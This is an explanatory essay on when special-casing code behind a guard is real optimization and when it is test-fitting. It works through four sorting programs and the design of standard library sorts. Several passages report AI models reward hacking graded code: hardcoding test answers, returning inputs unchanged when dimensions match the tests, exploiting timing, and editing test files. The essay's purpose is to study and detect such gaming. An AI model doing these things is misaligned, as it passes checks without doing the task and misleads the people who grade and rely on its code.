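# Special cases with a correct general fallback: legitimate optimization or fitting the tests?

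## Guards, fast paths and the question about graded code

Programs often contain more than one way to compute the same answer. For example, a function that raises a whole number x to the power n might first test whether `n == 2`. If so, it returns x times x; otherwise, it runs a loop that works for any n. The guard is the run-time check that decides where an input goes. The fast path is the specialized code that runs when the check succeeds, and the general path, or fallback, is the code that runs when it fails. The fallback should handle any valid input. Network routers use a similar arrangement, with dedicated circuits that forward ordinary packets and software on a control processor that handles packets containing errors or special control information. A fast path is useful when it covers the most common inputs and the guard takes little time compared with the time the fast path saves.

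AI models now write a great deal of code, and much of it is judged by automated tests. Some of that code is structured like an ordinary fast path, with a guard, special code behind it and a general routine for the rest, but the guard picks out the very inputs that the tests use. A simple rule for separating this code from real optimization is that special-casing is legitimate if a correct general path still exists. The rule gives the right answer in many ordinary cases, but it is much less clear that it works for code whose author was trying to pass tests.

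### How tests grade code

A program's specification is the function it should compute on all valid inputs. A sorting routine, for example, must return the same elements it was given, with the same number of copies of each, and no element may be larger than the one after it. A test checks the program on one input, either by comparing the result with an expected output or by checking some property of it. Graded code is code whose score, or reward in training, comes from such tests or from timings.

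According to *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), nearly all coding benchmarks count a task as solved if the submission passes a test suite that the designers fixed at publication. The paper calls the behavior that the tests pin down B(T) and the behavior that the task description requires B(P). In a well-formed task, B(T) lies inside B(P) and is usually smaller, so a program can pass the tests and still get wrong any required behavior that they don't cover. To find such errors, Yao and colleagues look for a "witness", a new test that checks something the task requires, that a trusted solution passes and that the submission fails. They found witnesses against 1,545 (34.4%) of 4,487 passing submissions from AI agents on five benchmarks. This figure includes both overlooked cases and deliberate gaming, so it measures how often passing submissions were shown to be wrong, not how often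 models cheat.

When the goal is speed, graders measure running time as well as correctness. *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) divides the original program's running time by the new program's, and reports the ratio only after the new program has passed hidden correctness tests.

Training uses the same mechanism. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts, a grader scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, calls passing unit tests (small automated checks of single functions) a proxy for working code, and the training procedure has no other measure of whether the code works. The model may also see the tests. A sample prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) lists three test assertions for a function, with a warning that the grader will run them and mark the code incorrect if one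 fails.

A reward hack is a way of scoring well that defeats the purpose of the task. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes what may be the first recorded case in programming. GenProg, an early system that evolved programs by mutation and selection, had the task of sorting a list and produced a program that returned an empty list. The program passed because an empty list counts as sorted, and the checker tested only that part of the specification above. Other hacks exploit the way performance is measured. *CUDA-L1* (2025), which describes training a model to write faster code for graphics processors (GPUs), lists submissions that exploited the benchmark's timing method and others that returned before they had computed their output.

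Test overfitting is a narrower idea. It means that a program does better on the tests used for grading than on other inputs the specification covers. Measuring it doesn't require judging the author's intentions. The usual method is to run held-out tests, which the program's author did not see and could not optimize against. Gabor and colleagues held out a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and ran them after the AI agent had finished.

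Overfitting and reward hacking overlap, but either can occur without the other. In the experiments by Gabor and colleagues, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. The reviewers classed seven as reward hacks, four as legitimate attempts with a slow algorithm or a missed edge case, and three as heuristics, meaning partial methods that happened to suit the tests. A program that reward hacks by falsifying its measured running time may still return the right output for every input.

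### Four programs that sort a list

Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list of whole numbers, and that the author of the program can read the test suite. The suite has five inputs:

- the empty list
- a list with one element
- `[9, 4, 7, 4, 1]`, the only test in which a value repeats
- a shuffled list of 1,000 different numbers
- a list of 5,000 different numbers, which happens to be in order already

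A program must pass all five, and the passing program with the shortest total running time scores best. Four candidates follow.

```python
def program_1(xs):
    if len(xs) <= 16:
        return insertion_sort(xs)
    return merge_sort(xs)

def program_2(xs):
    if xs == [9, 4, 7, 4, 1]:
        return [1, 4, 4, 7, 9]
    return merge_sort(xs)

def program_3(xs):
    if xs == [9, 4, 7, 4, 1]:
        return [1, 4, 4, 7, 9]
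    return faulty_merge_sort(xs)   # loses duplicates

def program_4(xs):
    if len(xs) == 5000:
        return xs
    return merge_sort(xs)
```

Program 1 combines two textbook methods. Insertion sort takes the elements one at a time and slides each into its place among those before it. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. On a shuffled list of 5,000 elements, insertion sort needs about six million comparisons and merge sort fewer than 60,000. On a very short list, though, insertion sort tends to be faster because it has so little bookkeeping. Both methods are correct at every length, so if 16 is a poor choice of cutoff, the program will only run more slowly.

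Program 2 checks for one exact test list and returns a correct stored answer for it. It sorts every other list with a correct merge sort.

Program 3 has the same guard and the same stored answer, but the merge step in its general sort keeps only one of two equal elements. Given `[2, 2]`, it returns `[2]`. It passes the tests only because it stores the answer for `[9, 4, 7, 4, 1]`, the only test that would have exposed the fault.

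Program 4 returns any list of length 5,000 unchanged. This is the right answer on the one test of that length, and it takes almost no time. That improves the score considerably, because this list is the longest and would otherwise account for most of the running time. But Program 4 is right for only one of the 5000! ways to order 5,000 different numbers, a 16,326-digit figure.

All four programs pass all five tests. Held-out tests would quickly catch Program 3, which fails on any list with a repeated value except the stored one. Program 4 is harder to catch. If someone had held out tests at random, as Gabor and colleagues did, and the 5,000-element list had stayed visible, no held-out test would have had that length, so Program 4 would have passed those tests too.

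### Two readings of the criterion

Under the proposed rule, special-casing is legitimate if a correct general path still exists. Programs 1, 2 and 4 all contain a correct merge sort, so they pass, and only Program 3 fails.

The rule is right about programs that contain only stored answers. *Shallow Beliefs* gives an example, a function for merging two sorted lists that compares its arguments with three pairs from the tests and returns the matching answer. For any other pair it returns nothing. This is hard to defend as optimization, and the lack of a general path is a fair description of what is wrong with it. Auditors already use a similar rule. The checklist that Yao and colleagues give to their auditing agent flags chains of conditions keyed to the exact test inputs "with a generic-but-wrong fallback". Taken literally, that wording covers Program 3 but not Program 4, whose fallback is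 correct. The full auditing procedure would still refute Program 4, because a shuffled list of 5,000 numbers is a valid witness against it.

Program 4 counts as legitimate under the rule, which is a serious problem. The case is realistic. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) reports a GPU program from an AI model that returned its input unchanged whenever the dimensions matched the test's, with a working fallback for everything else. The problem comes from the phrase "a correct general path still exists", which can be read in two ways.

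The presence reading requires the code to contain a routine that would give the right answer for any valid input, while the whole-program reading requires the program itself, including the guard, to do so.

| Program | Special case | Correct general routine present? | Whole program correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insertion sort for 16 elements or fewer | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Stored answer for one test list | Yes | Yes |
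| 3 | Stored answer for one test list | No | No |
| 4 | Input returned unchanged at length 5,000 | Yes | No |

The two readings are easy to confuse because the presence reading suggests a convenient check, which is to delete the guard and test the remaining code on many inputs. Program 4 passes this check, but only a plain merge sort has been tested. The program a user would run skips merge sort for any list of length 5,000 and returns the list unchanged, even though length is no evidence that a list is sorted. Returning it unchanged would be correct if the guard first confirmed the order by comparing each element with its neighbor, which takes 4,999 comparisons.

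The whole-program reading does not imply the presence reading either. In a variant of Program 1, the insertion sort might have room for only 16 elements, and the routine for longer lists might give wrong answers on lists of fewer than 17. The guard never sends either routine a list it cannot handle, so the whole program is correct even though neither routine works for all lists. The presence reading therefore accepts some incorrect programs and rejects some correct ones, so it looks like the wrong test of correctness.

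Whole-program correctness is not enough to settle the question, however, because it treats Program 2 the same as Program 1. No input makes Program 2 return a wrong answer, but the only apparent reason for its special case is that a particular list appears in the tests. Researchers who have written rules for judging such code disagree about how to classify it. The coding rubric in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) counts a solution as a hack if it hardcodes the tests or passes them in any other way "without solving the task", and Program 2 both hardcodes a test and solves the task. The instructions that Gabor and colleagues wrote for their AI judge have a similar problem. They classify returning set outputs for known test inputs without solving the general problem as true reward hacking, but list detecting test patterns and returning precomputed answers under heuristics, noting that it "may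 be valid optimization".

*SpecBench* (2026) labels an optimization a reward hack when it improves the public score without improving a private one. By that standard, the stored answer in Program 2 is a small hack when speed is scored, because it saves a little time on the public test and none on lists the author has not seen. The cutoff in Program 1, by contrast, saves time on short lists in general.

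In *Omokage*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited GPU code from 28 AI models and assessed reward hacking separately from generality. Their rubric lists branches conditioned on problem size or input values as something to inspect for reward hacking, but it also lists size thresholds and special code for small sizes as ordinary optimization techniques. Such a branch is a hack only if it gains speed or score illegitimately, for instance by doing less work than the problem needs. For generality, they check only whether the program is correct on the inputs it would receive in general use, so a program that is fast on some inputs and slow but correct on others does not fail.

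Cui and colleagues doubt that a formula can separate valid specialization from exploiting a benchmark. They call the boundary "genuinely case-by-case", since fitting a program to a fixed workload can be sound engineering. If a service sorted `[9, 4, 7, 4, 1]` a million times a day, storing the answer would be sensible. They suggest replacing the test data with equivalent data and checking whether the gain survives. It would survive in Program 1 but vanish in Program 2, though Program 2's output would still be correct.

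Grading can also depend on the agent's conduct, which the finished code may not reveal. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), 14 attempts at programming problems produced correct output but were counted as not solved because an AI judge had flagged the agent's behavior as suspicious. Ten of the 14 involved edits to the test files. Neither reading of the criterion addresses how the agent went about the task.

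Theory gives the conditions under which a special case leaves a program correct. Sorting libraries, compilers, numerical libraries and caches show how engineers meet those conditions in deployed software, and failures in that software show what happens when the conditions aren't met. More direct evidence about Programs 2 and 4 comes from controlled tests, audits of AI-written code and an experiment that selects programs by benchmark score.

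## When a program with a special case is still correct

The four sorting programs share one structure. Write f for the specification, P for the guard, s for the fast path and g for the general path. On a valid input x, the whole program h returns:

```
h(x) = s(x)    if P(x) holds
h(x) = g(x)    if P(x) fails
```

The program is correct if h(x) = f(x) for every valid x. This is true exactly when both of the following hold:

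- The fast-path condition: s(x) = f(x) for every valid x where P(x) holds.
- The fallback condition: g(x) = f(x) for every valid x where P(x) fails.

To prove it, suppose both conditions hold, and take any valid x. If P(x) holds, the program returns s(x), which equals f(x) by the fast-path condition. If P(x) fails, it returns g(x), which equals f(x) by the fallback condition. Now suppose instead that the program is correct on every valid input. Wherever P(x) holds, the program returns s(x), and its output is f(x) by assumption, so s(x) = f(x). Wherever P(x) fails, the same argument with g gives the fallback condition.

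The proof assumes that the guard always finishes and leaves the input unchanged. It also assumes one right answer per input, as in sorting whole numbers. If the specification allows several answers, the proof still works with "equals f(x)" replaced by "is an answer that f allows".

Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, generalized this to any number of branches. A guarded command is code that may run only if a condition, its guard, is true. A set of guarded commands always produces an acceptable result if at least one guard holds and every command whose guard holds produces an acceptable result. When the guards are "P" and "not P", one of them always holds, so only the two conditions above remain. The fast-path condition alone is an example of conditional equivalence (Kawaguchi, Lahiri and Rebelo, 2010, *Conditional equivalence*), which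 requires two programs to agree only on a subset of inputs.

### What a correct general path leaves open

The fast-path condition doesn't mention g, so a correct general path is no evidence that the fast path is correct, as Program 4 shows.

The program also never runs g on an input that satisfies P, so g can be wrong on those inputs without doing harm. This happens in the variant of Program 1 whose routine for long lists fails on short ones. But a guard can hide a fault in the same way, as in Program 3.

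If every test satisfies P, the tests give no information about g. Replacing g with code that always returns an empty list would not change any test result. In a mixed suite, only the tests that don't satisfy P are evidence about g. Program 3 sends four of its five tests to the faulty merge sort, but none of those four lists has a repeated value.

The presence reading of the criterion requires g to equal f on every valid input, which is stricter than the fallback condition, but it requires nothing of s.

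### Guards that protect the answer and guards that only save time

The guard in Program 1 is a speed-only guard because the fast-path condition holds for any cutoff. If a programmer typed 16,000 instead of 16, long lists would take far longer to sort but would still be sorted correctly.

Compare a routine that sorts exactly three elements:

```python
def sort_3(xs):
    a, b, c = xs[0], xs[1], xs[2]
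    if b < a: a, b = b, a
    if c < b: b, c = c, b
    if b < a: a, b = b, a
    return [a, b, c]
```

This code has no loop, so it can be faster than insertion sort at the one length it handles. With the guard `len(xs) == 3`, it is always correct. If the guard were `len(xs) >= 3`, the program would return `[4, 7, 9]` for `[9, 4, 7, 4, 1]`, losing two elements. Correctness here depends on the guard being sound, meaning that it holds only for inputs on which the fast path gives the specified result.

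*Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (Lampson, 2020) makes a similar distinction between hints and soft state. A hint is information that, if right, lets a program skip a slow computation. It is quick to check, and a backup path works if it is wrong. Soft state needs no check, because acting on it when it is wrong is only inefficient. Routing tables are a common example of soft state, since a network can usually recover from a badly routed packet.

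In *Hints for Computer System Design* (1983), which the later paper extends, Lampson requires a program to check a hint before taking any action it cannot undo. On the Alto, an early personal computer, every disk page had a label identifying its file. The operating system kept separate tables for finding pages quickly, but these could be out of date, so it checked the label before writing to a page. If the tables were wrong, it could rebuild them by scanning the disk.

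Dijkstra finds a sound guard by starting with the code and working out its weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition under which the code is certain to give the required result. For example, if a program must set m to the larger of x and y, the command `m := x` works exactly when x ≥ y, so x ≥ y becomes its guard. The command `m := y` gets the guard y ≥ x. When x equals y, both guards hold, and the programmer can choose either command, for instance the faster one. A guard added only for speed selects between two correct commands in this way on every input.

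The weakest precondition for Program 4's fast path is that the list is already in order. Its guard checks only the list's length, so it is unsound. The stored answer in Programs 2 and 3 is right for all 60 arrangements of 1, 4, 4, 7 and 9. The guard there accepts only one of them, so it is sound but much narrower than it has to be.

Narrow guards are often deliberate. When a property is hard to guarantee exactly, Lampson suggests looking for a stronger one that is easier to guarantee. Compiler developers use the same idea when a peephole optimization (a rewrite of a few neighboring instructions) turns out to be wrong. They typically fix it by strengthening its precondition, according to *ALIVE-INFER* (Menendez and Nagarakatte, 2017). Adding an order check to Program 4 would be a repair of this kind.

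Strengthening a guard sends more inputs to g, though, which can make a correct program incorrect. Suppose someone lowers the cutoff from 16 to 8 in the variant of Program 1. Lists of 9 to 16 elements now go to a routine that gives wrong answers on them. This can't happen if g is right on every valid input. That seems to me the best argument for the presence reading, as a rule about maintenance if not about correctness. Flückiger, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Correctness of Speculative Optimizations with Dynamic Deoptimization*, prove results about compilers that specialize running programs, and they similarly require that falling back be correct even when the fast code's assumption holds.

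### Deriving the fast path from the general path

A correct general path can be evidence that the fast path is correct if the programmer or a tool derived the fast path from it. The classical technique is partial evaluation, which takes a general program and some facts about its input, does all the work that depends only on those facts in advance, and leaves a smaller program to do the rest. For example, a power function might start with 1 and multiply it by x in a loop that runs n times. If n is known to be 2, the loop runs twice, and because multiplying by 1 changes nothing, the function reduces to x times x.

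If the partial evaluator works properly, the resulting s gives the same answers as g wherever P holds, including any wrong ones.

Partial evaluation could have produced Program 2, because when the whole input is known in advance, the sorting can be done in advance and only the answer stored. It could not have produced the stored answer in Program 3 from that program's general path, because the faulty merge sort turns `[9, 4, 7, 4, 1]` into `[1, 4, 7, 9]`. Since the stored answer and the general path disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. Partial evaluation could not have produced Program 4 either, because sorting a list of known length still requires comparing its elements.

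Fast code can also come from a search rather than a derivation. A superoptimizer searches for a faster sequence of instructions to replace a given piece of code. *Conditionally correct superoptimization* (Sharma, 2015) describes one for x86 processors that produces code equivalent to the original only when the inputs meet certain preconditions. Finding useful preconditions and proving that the two versions agree under them is hard, especially when the code contains loops. The optimized code was often several times faster than the output of production compilers.

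### Conditions that change while the program runs

In the sorting programs, P depends only on the list. The problem is harder in operating systems, because the "input" includes the machine's state, which keeps changing.

Pu, Autrey and colleagues (1995), in *Optimistic Incremental Specialization*, studied the `read` call of HP-UX, a commercial version of Unix. Programs use this call to get data from a file. On every call, the general routine works out what kind of file it has, locks shared records and finds the data. Much of this is unnecessary when only one process is using an ordinary local file and it reads the file in sequence. Pu and colleagues therefore had the system create a specialized routine whenever a program opened a suitable file.

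That routine relied on some facts that could stop being true while the file was open, which the researchers call quasi-invariants. They put guards in the other system calls that could make these facts false, such as the call that duplicates a process along with its open files. When a guard detected a change, the system usually replaced the specialized `read` with the general one, a step they call replugging.

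The fast-path condition therefore has to hold over time. *Specialization Tools and Techniques for Systematic Optimization of System Software* (McNamee, Walpole and colleagues, 2001) says that specialization preserves correctness only if the facts it relies on hold while the specialized code is running. A program can check those facts each time it uses them or each time something might change them. The second option takes less computation when uses greatly outnumber changes, but it is easier to get wrong, because a single unguarded change is enough to leave the fast path running on a false assumption.

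Pu and colleagues found guards hard to place because an operating system kernel is large and many parts of it can alter the same data. McNamee and colleagues built a tool that searches the source code for statements that need a guard, and another that uses the processor's memory protection to catch any changes the first tool missed. The second tool makes every write to a protected page about 1,000 times slower, so they recommend it only for debugging.

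### What a special case costs and saves

A correct special case may still be a waste of time. Let p be the share of inputs that the guard captures. Then:

```
expected time = guard + p × fast + (1 − p) × general
```

Here "fast" is the average time of s on the inputs the guard captures, and "general" is the average time of g on the others. The special case saves time overall if p times the average time saved on a captured input is more than the time the guard takes. The time saved on a captured input is the time g would have taken on that same input minus the time s takes. In Program 1 the captured inputs are short lists, which merge sort also handles quickly, so the saving per list is small even if short lists are common.

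Suppose the guard takes 10 nanoseconds, the fast path takes 100, and the general path takes 1,000 on any input. Also suppose that every test input satisfies the guard, but only one input in a thousand does in ordinary use.

| | p | Expected time | Time with g alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the tests | 1 | 10 + 100 = 110 ns | 1,000 ns |
| In use | 0.001 | 10 + 0.1 + 999 = 1,009.1 ns | 1,000 ns |

The program runs about nine times as fast as before in the tests but 0.9% slower for users. Both measurements are accurate, and the program may be correct on every input. With these timings, at least 1.1% of inputs have to match the guard for the program to run no slower overall than before.

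How often each input occurs affects the benefit of a special case but not its correctness. The program must be correct for every valid input, however rare. The benefit is an average, so it can disappear when users start sending different data, even if the code hasn't changed.

The share p also affects how easily testing can find a bad fast path. If s in this example were wrong on every input it handled, a test of ten inputs drawn at random from ordinary use would miss the error 99% of the time. Catching it with 95% probability would take about 3,000 inputs.

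In Lampson's version of the cost formula, p is the share of cases that take the slow path. If reading from a cache (a small, fast store of recently used data) takes 1 nanosecond, reading from main memory takes 100, and 1% of requests miss the cache, the average request takes about 2 nanoseconds. That is twice as long as a hit, but 50 times faster than going to main memory every time.

In the HP-UX measurements, the general routine took 3,540 processor cycles to read one byte, and the specialized one took 979. Checking for the specialized version and coordinating with the replugging code accounted for 35 cycles per call. Even if every `read` took those 35 extra cycles, the special case would save time overall if it handled as few as 1.5% of one-byte reads.

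With the special case, opening a file took 355 cycles longer, and going back to the general routine took about 535 cycles in the simplest case. A program that opened a file and read a single byte still saved time overall, but one that opened it and never read it lost time. The saving shrank as reads grew, falling to 12% at 64 kilobytes, because most of the time went to copying data, which both versions had to do.

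### The four sorting programs under both tests

| Program | Fast path right where the guard holds? | General path right where the guard fails? | Speed compared with a plain merge sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Tends to be faster on short lists |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Faster on one list, very slightly slower on others |
| 3 | Yes | No | Irrelevant while the output is wrong |
| 4 | No | Yes | Irrelevant while the output is wrong |

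Programs 1 and 2 are both correct, so they differ only in benefit. Unless `[9, 4, 7, 4, 1]` is a common input, Program 2 makes an extra comparison on every call for almost no benefit.

The test suite would not reveal this difference and would rank Program 4 first. A plain merge sort needs roughly 38,500 comparisons for the five tests, and about 30,000 of them are for the list of 5,000 numbers already in order. Program 4 skips all 30,000. The special case in Program 1 affects fewer than ten comparisons, because the three short lists in the suite have only six elements in total.

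With the order check added, Program 4 is correct, and it is faster on the long test list, where 4,999 comparisons replace about 30,000. The length check is then unnecessary, since returning an ordered list unchanged is correct at any length. On a shuffled list of different numbers, the order check adds fewer than two comparisons on average, because it can stop at the first pair that is out of order.

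## Sorting routines in standard libraries

Program 1 is a simplified version of what most sorting libraries do. The sort function that comes with a programming language usually contains two or three algorithms and switches between them while sorting a single list.

### How introsort changes method

Quicksort chooses one element, called the pivot, and partitions the others by moving smaller elements to its left and larger ones to its right. It then sorts each side in the same way. If the pivots fall near the middle, the total work for n elements grows roughly as n log n. If every pivot is the smallest or largest element left, each partition puts only the pivot in its final place, and the work grows as n².

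David Musser's introsort (1997) keeps the speed of quicksort and removes this worst case. The open-source compiler project LLVM uses a version of it for `std::sort`, the standard sorting function in C++. In a 2026 copy of its C++ library, libc++, the code handles each range of the list like this:

1. If the range has five elements or fewer, use a routine written for that exact length.
2. If it has fewer than 24, use insertion sort.
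3. If 2 × log₂ n partitions (with the logarithm rounded down) have already led to this range, use heapsort.
4. Otherwise, choose a pivot, partition the range and apply the same steps to both sides.

For 5,000 elements, the limit in step 3 is 24 partitions. Perfect halving would bring every range below 24 elements after eight partitions, so the limit allows for many poor pivots. Heapsort builds a tree-like structure and repeatedly removes its largest element. It takes n log n time on any input, but is about half as fast as quicksort on shuffled data, according to *Pattern-defeating Quicksort* (Peters, 2021).

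For years, libc++'s sort had no heapsort fallback. Peters (2014) reported this as a bug and attached a patch. The LLVM bug report includes comparison counts for input constructed to produce bad pivots. With 6,400 elements, libc++ made 5,264,298 comparisons, while GNU's C++ library, which already had the fallback, made 244,850. Doubling the input from 3,200 to 6,400 elements multiplied the count by 3.7 in libc++ and by 2.2 in GNU's library. Nilay Vaish's patch, *Add introsort to avoid O(n^2) behavior* (2021), added the fallback seven years after the bug report.

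Few users would have noticed that the heapsort fallback was missing. Kutenin (2022), in *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond*, reports that one in several thousand calls at Google reached heapsort, and that adding it brought no statistically significant speedup. The fallback mainly protects against maliciously chosen data. Muqaddas (2015), in *Triple State QuickSort*, describes an attacker who enters such data into an accounting system and waits for someone to sort it.

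### Why insertion sort handles the short ranges

Insertion sort doesn't use fewer comparisons on average than plain quicksort, even on the short lists where it is often said to be better. In a shuffled list of distinct values, inserting the i-th element takes (i + 1)/2 − 1/i comparisons on average. Adding these up from i = 2 to n gives the first formula below. The second is the average for plain quicksort, counting n − 1 comparisons for each partition of n elements. H(n) is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

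```
insertion sort:  n(n + 3)/4 − H(n)
quicksort:       2(n + 1)H(n) − 4n
```

| Elements | Insertion sort | Quicksort |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| 16 | 73 | 51 |
| 24 | 158 | 93 |
| 100 | 2,570 | 648 |
| 5,000 | 6,253,741 | 70,963 |

Quicksort and insertion sort make the same number of comparisons at two and three elements, and quicksort makes fewer from four onward. Insertion sort is still faster on short ranges because, like Program 1, it does little bookkeeping. It doesn't choose a pivot or make further function calls, and it mostly moves elements to neighboring positions. At 5,000 elements, insertion sort makes 88 times as many comparisons as quicksort, far too many for the lighter bookkeeping to offset.

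In *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries*, Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues (2015) timed textbook versions of the standard algorithms on small random inputs, averaging over 100 million runs on an Intel processor. Insertion sort was clearly the fastest. They then sorted lists of 10,000 elements with quicksort, using insertion sort for the short ranges. This cut total running time by 2% to 12%, depending on the length at which they switched to insertion sort.

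Programmers choose the cutoff by measurement, and their choices vary. Codish and colleagues give 4 and 8 as typical values, with 4 in the GNU C library. The first C++ library used 16, and Go's library uses 12. Peters puts the usual range at 16 to 32. Before its recent rewrite, libc++ had a cutoff of 30 for simple types such as integers and 6 for types that are harder to copy, such as strings, but it now has one cutoff for all types.

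The best cutoff depends on the data and on the processor, particularly its cache and how much time it loses when it mispredicts a branch. Kutenin's slides for CppCon (2023), a C++ conference, compare the old and new versions of libc++. On random lists of 16 elements, the new code was 21% faster for strings but 11% slower for integers. The higher cutoff may explain much of the gain for strings, because the old code would have partitioned a list of 16. On integer lists of 262,144 elements, the new code took 44% less time, mainly because it partitions with fewer unpredictable branches.

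The cutoff below which a library uses insertion sort instead of quicksort exists only for speed, but moving it can still change the output. Insertion sort keeps equal elements in their original order, while quicksort may rearrange them. If a program sorts customers by city, two customers from the same city may keep their order in a list of 20 and swap places in a list of 200. Both results are correct, because `std::sort` doesn't guarantee the order of equal elements. Google's engineers shuffled lists before sorting them in test builds to find code that relied on that order. Kutenin says a couple of thousand tests did, and that fixing them took about a year.

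Callers can also break the rules without noticing. `std::sort` accepts a comparison function, which must return false when it compares an element with itself. With the old cutoff of 30, a function that broke this rule could work on 30 integers and crash the program on 31, because only the partitioning code relied on the rule to stay inside the list. A user who tested only short lists would never have run that code.

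### Counting bad partitions and finding existing order

Recursion depth is a crude measure of how well quicksort is doing. Peters observed that introsort often starts badly on patterned input, recovers once a few partitions have broken up the pattern, and still switches to heapsort because of the bad start. Pattern-defeating quicksort, or pdqsort, counts bad partitions instead of depth.

A partition is bad if the smaller side gets less than one eighth of the elements. A counter starts at log n and goes down by one at each bad partition. When it reaches zero, the algorithm switches to heapsort for that range. Each branch of the recursion has its own counter, so bad partitions in one part of the list don't affect the rest.

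The threshold comes from a calculation. If every partition puts a share p of the elements on one side, quicksort's running time relative to perfect halving approaches 1/H₂(p) on long lists, where

```
H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)
```

Splits of 80 to 20 add only about 40% to the work of even splits. At p = 1/8 the work is 1.84 times that of even splits, close to the point where heapsort would do as well. One eighth is also quick to compute. Peters notes that p can be adjusted for a different processor or fallback.

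After a bad partition, pdqsort also swaps some of the next pivot candidates with elements about a quarter and three quarters of the way through the range. This often breaks up the pattern before the counter runs out. In Peters's benchmarks, pdqsort was slower than GNU's introsort only on long lists of random integers, by about 4.5%, and a version of pdqsort with fewer branches was roughly twice as fast on those lists.

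Pdqsort also has a fast path for lists that are already in order. Peters took it from libc++. If every element is already on the correct side before partitioning, the code runs insertion sort on both sides but stops early if it has to move more than a few elements (eight in libc++). If insertion sort reaches the end of a side without exceeding the limit, that side is sorted. Otherwise quicksort continues. This is a practical form of the order check that would repair Program 4. Kutenin measured the older libc++ at 4.5 times the speed of GNU's library on ascending input. Such input is common at Google, where a frequently used routine sorts message fields that are often nearly in order already.

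Timsort, which Tim Peters wrote for Python in 2002, is built around existing order. It works through the list from the left:

1. It finds the next run, a stretch that is already ascending or strictly descending, and reverses it if it is descending.
2. If the run is shorter than a minimum length, usually between 32 and 64 in Python, it adds the following elements by insertion sort until the run is long enough.
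3. It merges neighboring runs, using a rule that keeps the lengths of merged runs fairly balanced. (An early version of this rule had a bug that went unnoticed for years.)

If a long list begins 3, 5, 8, 6, the first run is 3, 5, 8. Timsort inserts the 6 between 5 and 8 and keeps inserting elements until the run reaches its minimum length. A list already in order is a single run and needs no merging. In Peters's benchmarks, Timsort was fastest on every input with long runs. Timsort uses insertion sort to prepare pieces for merging, which introsort does not, but both use it on short stretches for the same reason.

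### Routines for exactly three, four or five elements

A routine that sorts inputs of one fixed length can use a sorting network, which is a fixed sequence of compare-and-swap steps. Three elements need three steps, four need five, and five need nine. The sequence doesn't depend on the data, so the code can avoid branches by using conditional moves, instructions that copy a value only if the last comparison came out a certain way. Branches are slow when the processor mispredicts them and has to discard work it has started.

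Researchers disagree about how much sorting networks help. Codish and colleagues found no real benefit from networks written with ordinary branches. Branch-free networks sorted short lists more than three times as fast as insertion sort, and quicksort that used them for short ranges took 7% to 23% less time on 10,000 elements than quicksort with no special routine for those ranges. Yet by their formulas, using networks for ranges of up to 14 elements adds about 4,000 comparisons to the 156,000 that quicksort makes on 10,000 elements. Peters tried small networks in pdqsort and could not beat insertion sort. He suspects that insertion sort's shorter code leaves more room in the processor's cache, which matters more inside a full sorting routine than in a test of short lists alone.

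*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes how DeepMind's AlphaDev searched for better routines for sorting a fixed number of elements. AlphaDev played a game in which each move added one processor instruction to a program. The reward depended on whether the program sorted a set of test inputs and on how short or fast it was. AlphaDev's routine for three elements had 17 instructions, compared with 18 for the best human version. For four elements it matched the human count of 28, and for five it needed 42 instead of 46. A brute-force search confirmed that no program with fewer than 17 instructions sorts three elements.

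The saving for three elements comes from a shortcut. Call the three values A, B and C. The first comparison puts B and C in order, so that B ≤ C. The remaining steps of the standard network then produce these outputs:

| Position | Standard network | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| First | min(A, B, C) | min(A, B) |
| Second | max(min(A, C), B) | max(min(A, C), B) |
| Third | max(A, C) | max(A, C) |

Since B ≤ C, C can be the smallest only if it equals B, so leaving it out of the first minimum changes nothing. Without the earlier comparison, the shortcut would be wrong. For A = 9, B = 7 and C = 4, the formulas on the right give 7, 7, 9, which loses the 4. The code doesn't check at run time that B ≤ C, since the preceding instructions always guarantee it and a check would waste time. A comment in LLVM's code states the assumption, which matters if someone reuses the function elsewhere.

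AlphaDev's routine for lists of up to four elements uses a similar idea. The human-written version checks the length and calls a separate sorting network for each length. AlphaDev's version sorts the first three elements if there are at least three, then, if there is a fourth, runs a simplified routine that relies on the first three being in order. The version tuned for speed took about 5% less time than the human-written one.

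LLVM adopted routines for three, four and five elements based on AlphaDev's results. Mankowitz and colleagues report speed gains of up to 70% on lists of five and about 1.7% on lists longer than 250,000. They credit both the branch-free code and the new shortcut. Kutenin thinks nearly all of the gain came from removing branches, because a modern processor can run the deleted instruction in parallel with other work, so deleting it is unlikely to measurably affect a benchmark. The small gain on long lists is consistent with both explanations, since a large sort spends most of its time partitioning.

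These routines were graded by tests, but for such short lists the tests can cover every case. If a program only compares elements with one another and moves them, its behavior depends only on their relative order. Three elements have 13 possible orders, counting ties, and five have 541. A routine that sorts all of them correctly is correct for every input of that length, whatever the search was rewarded for. Mankowitz and colleagues say that their tests for three elements included every unsorted sequence.

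AlphaDev also wrote a version of a function that decodes numbers from a compact data format, using 80 test inputs chosen to cover common cases. Its version was about three times as fast as the human one on single values. Eighty inputs can't include every number the format can encode, so passing them is much weaker evidence of correctness than passing all 541 orders of five elements.

### What the libraries use now

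As of 2026, hybrid sorts are standard in all four languages below. A stable sort keeps equal elements in their original order.

| Function | Main method | Short ranges | Protection against bad pivots |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ `std::sort`, libc++ | Introsort with parts of pdqsort | Fixed routines up to 5, insertion sort up to 23 | Heapsort |
| C++ `std::sort`, GNU | Introsort | Insertion sort, cutoff 16 | Heapsort |
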